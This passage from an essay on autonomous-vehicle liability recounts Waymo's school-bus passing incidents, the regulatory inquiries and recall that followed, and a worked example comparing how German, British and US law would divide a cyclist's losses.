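Waymo's recall falls between these two cases. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October and reasoned that other incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

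Waymo's engineers found that two parts of the software had interacted badly. The cars had long had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it drive on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows that Waymo described this mechanism but left the form's field for the cause blank. Waymo did not state whether the change in prediction came from new code, new training data or both.

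In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving in Austin, Texas, while children travel to and from school, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall. Nine days later, the agency sent formal questions in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), asking for video of each incident and a brief explanation of the car's decision. If the behaviour was "not fully interpretable" from the video, Waymo had to add views of what the car had perceived and planned. This comes closer than the questions to Tesla to asking why the car behaved as it did, but it still concerns the decision on the road and not the training behind it.

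The recall report gives a fairly clear record of who decided what inside Waymo. Its Field Safety Committee approved an urgent update on 30 October, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The update stopped the cars from prioritising getting out of the way over waiting for a school bus. Waymo reported no collisions from that behaviour. On 2 December, after also considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles.

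Austin ISD, the city's school district, had counted 19 illegal passes of its school buses by its letter of November 2025, five of them after Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five cars may not have received the update yet, but a missing update can't explain another pass on 12 January 2026. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin that day and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Another Waymo car passed a bus in Austin on 25 March (Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*).

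The January error is easy to trace to one person's answer, but Waymo chose to let that answer decide whether the car moved. Philip Koopman, an expert in the Toyota case over Jean Bookout's crash, is more critical of Waymo's process. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he counts two failed fixes and roughly estimates that Waymo's cars commit this offence perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. His objection to relying on a company's word that it has fixed a behaviour doesn't depend on the exact figure.

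### One loss in three systems

Suppose a taxi company buys a driverless car from a developer, and the car injures a cyclist during a close pass. The cyclist's losses are 200,000 in the local currency. Neither the cyclist nor the taxi company did anything wrong. Careless work by the developer's labelling firm contributed to the car's habit of passing closely, and the labelling firm's contract limits what it owes the developer to 30,000.

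The division below also assumes that the German court leaves 20% of the cost with the keeper's insurer, for the ordinary risk of running a car. It assumes that the US case is in a state with several liability, where the jury finds the developer 85% responsible and the labelling firm 15%.

| | Germany | Britain, for an authorised car | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the cyclist | Insurer: €200,000 | Insurer: £200,000 | Developer: $170,000; labelling firm: $30,000 |
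| Insurer's final cost | €40,000 | £0 | $0 |
| Developer's final cost | €130,000 | £170,000 | $170,000 |
| Labelling firm's final cost | €30,000 | £30,000 | $30,000 |
| If nobody can prove a defect or fault | Insurer bears €200,000 | Insurer bears £200,000 | Cyclist bears $200,000 |

In Germany the insurer recovers €160,000 from the developer, which then recovers €30,000 from the labelling firm. In Britain the insurer recovers everything, because the developer owes the insurer whatever the developer owed the cyclist. In the United States the taxi firm was not at fault, so its insurer owes nothing, and the cyclist has to win claims against the developer and the labelling firm. If the labelling firm is insolvent, the American cyclist loses $30,000, whereas in Germany and Britain the developer bears that loss.

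The last row shows the biggest difference for the cyclist. A German or British cyclist receives the same compensation whether or not anyone can explain the close pass. An American cyclist who cannot prove a defect or carelessness may have to rely on health insurance alone.

The German or British insurer has to prove that the car was defective, which it can do by measuring how closely the car passes bicycles. Only the developer, when it claims against the labelling firm, has to show that particular ratings were careless and contributed to this behaviour. The developer could gain at most 30,000, which would rarely justify retraining a large model several times to find out, so it will often pay the labelling firm's share as well.
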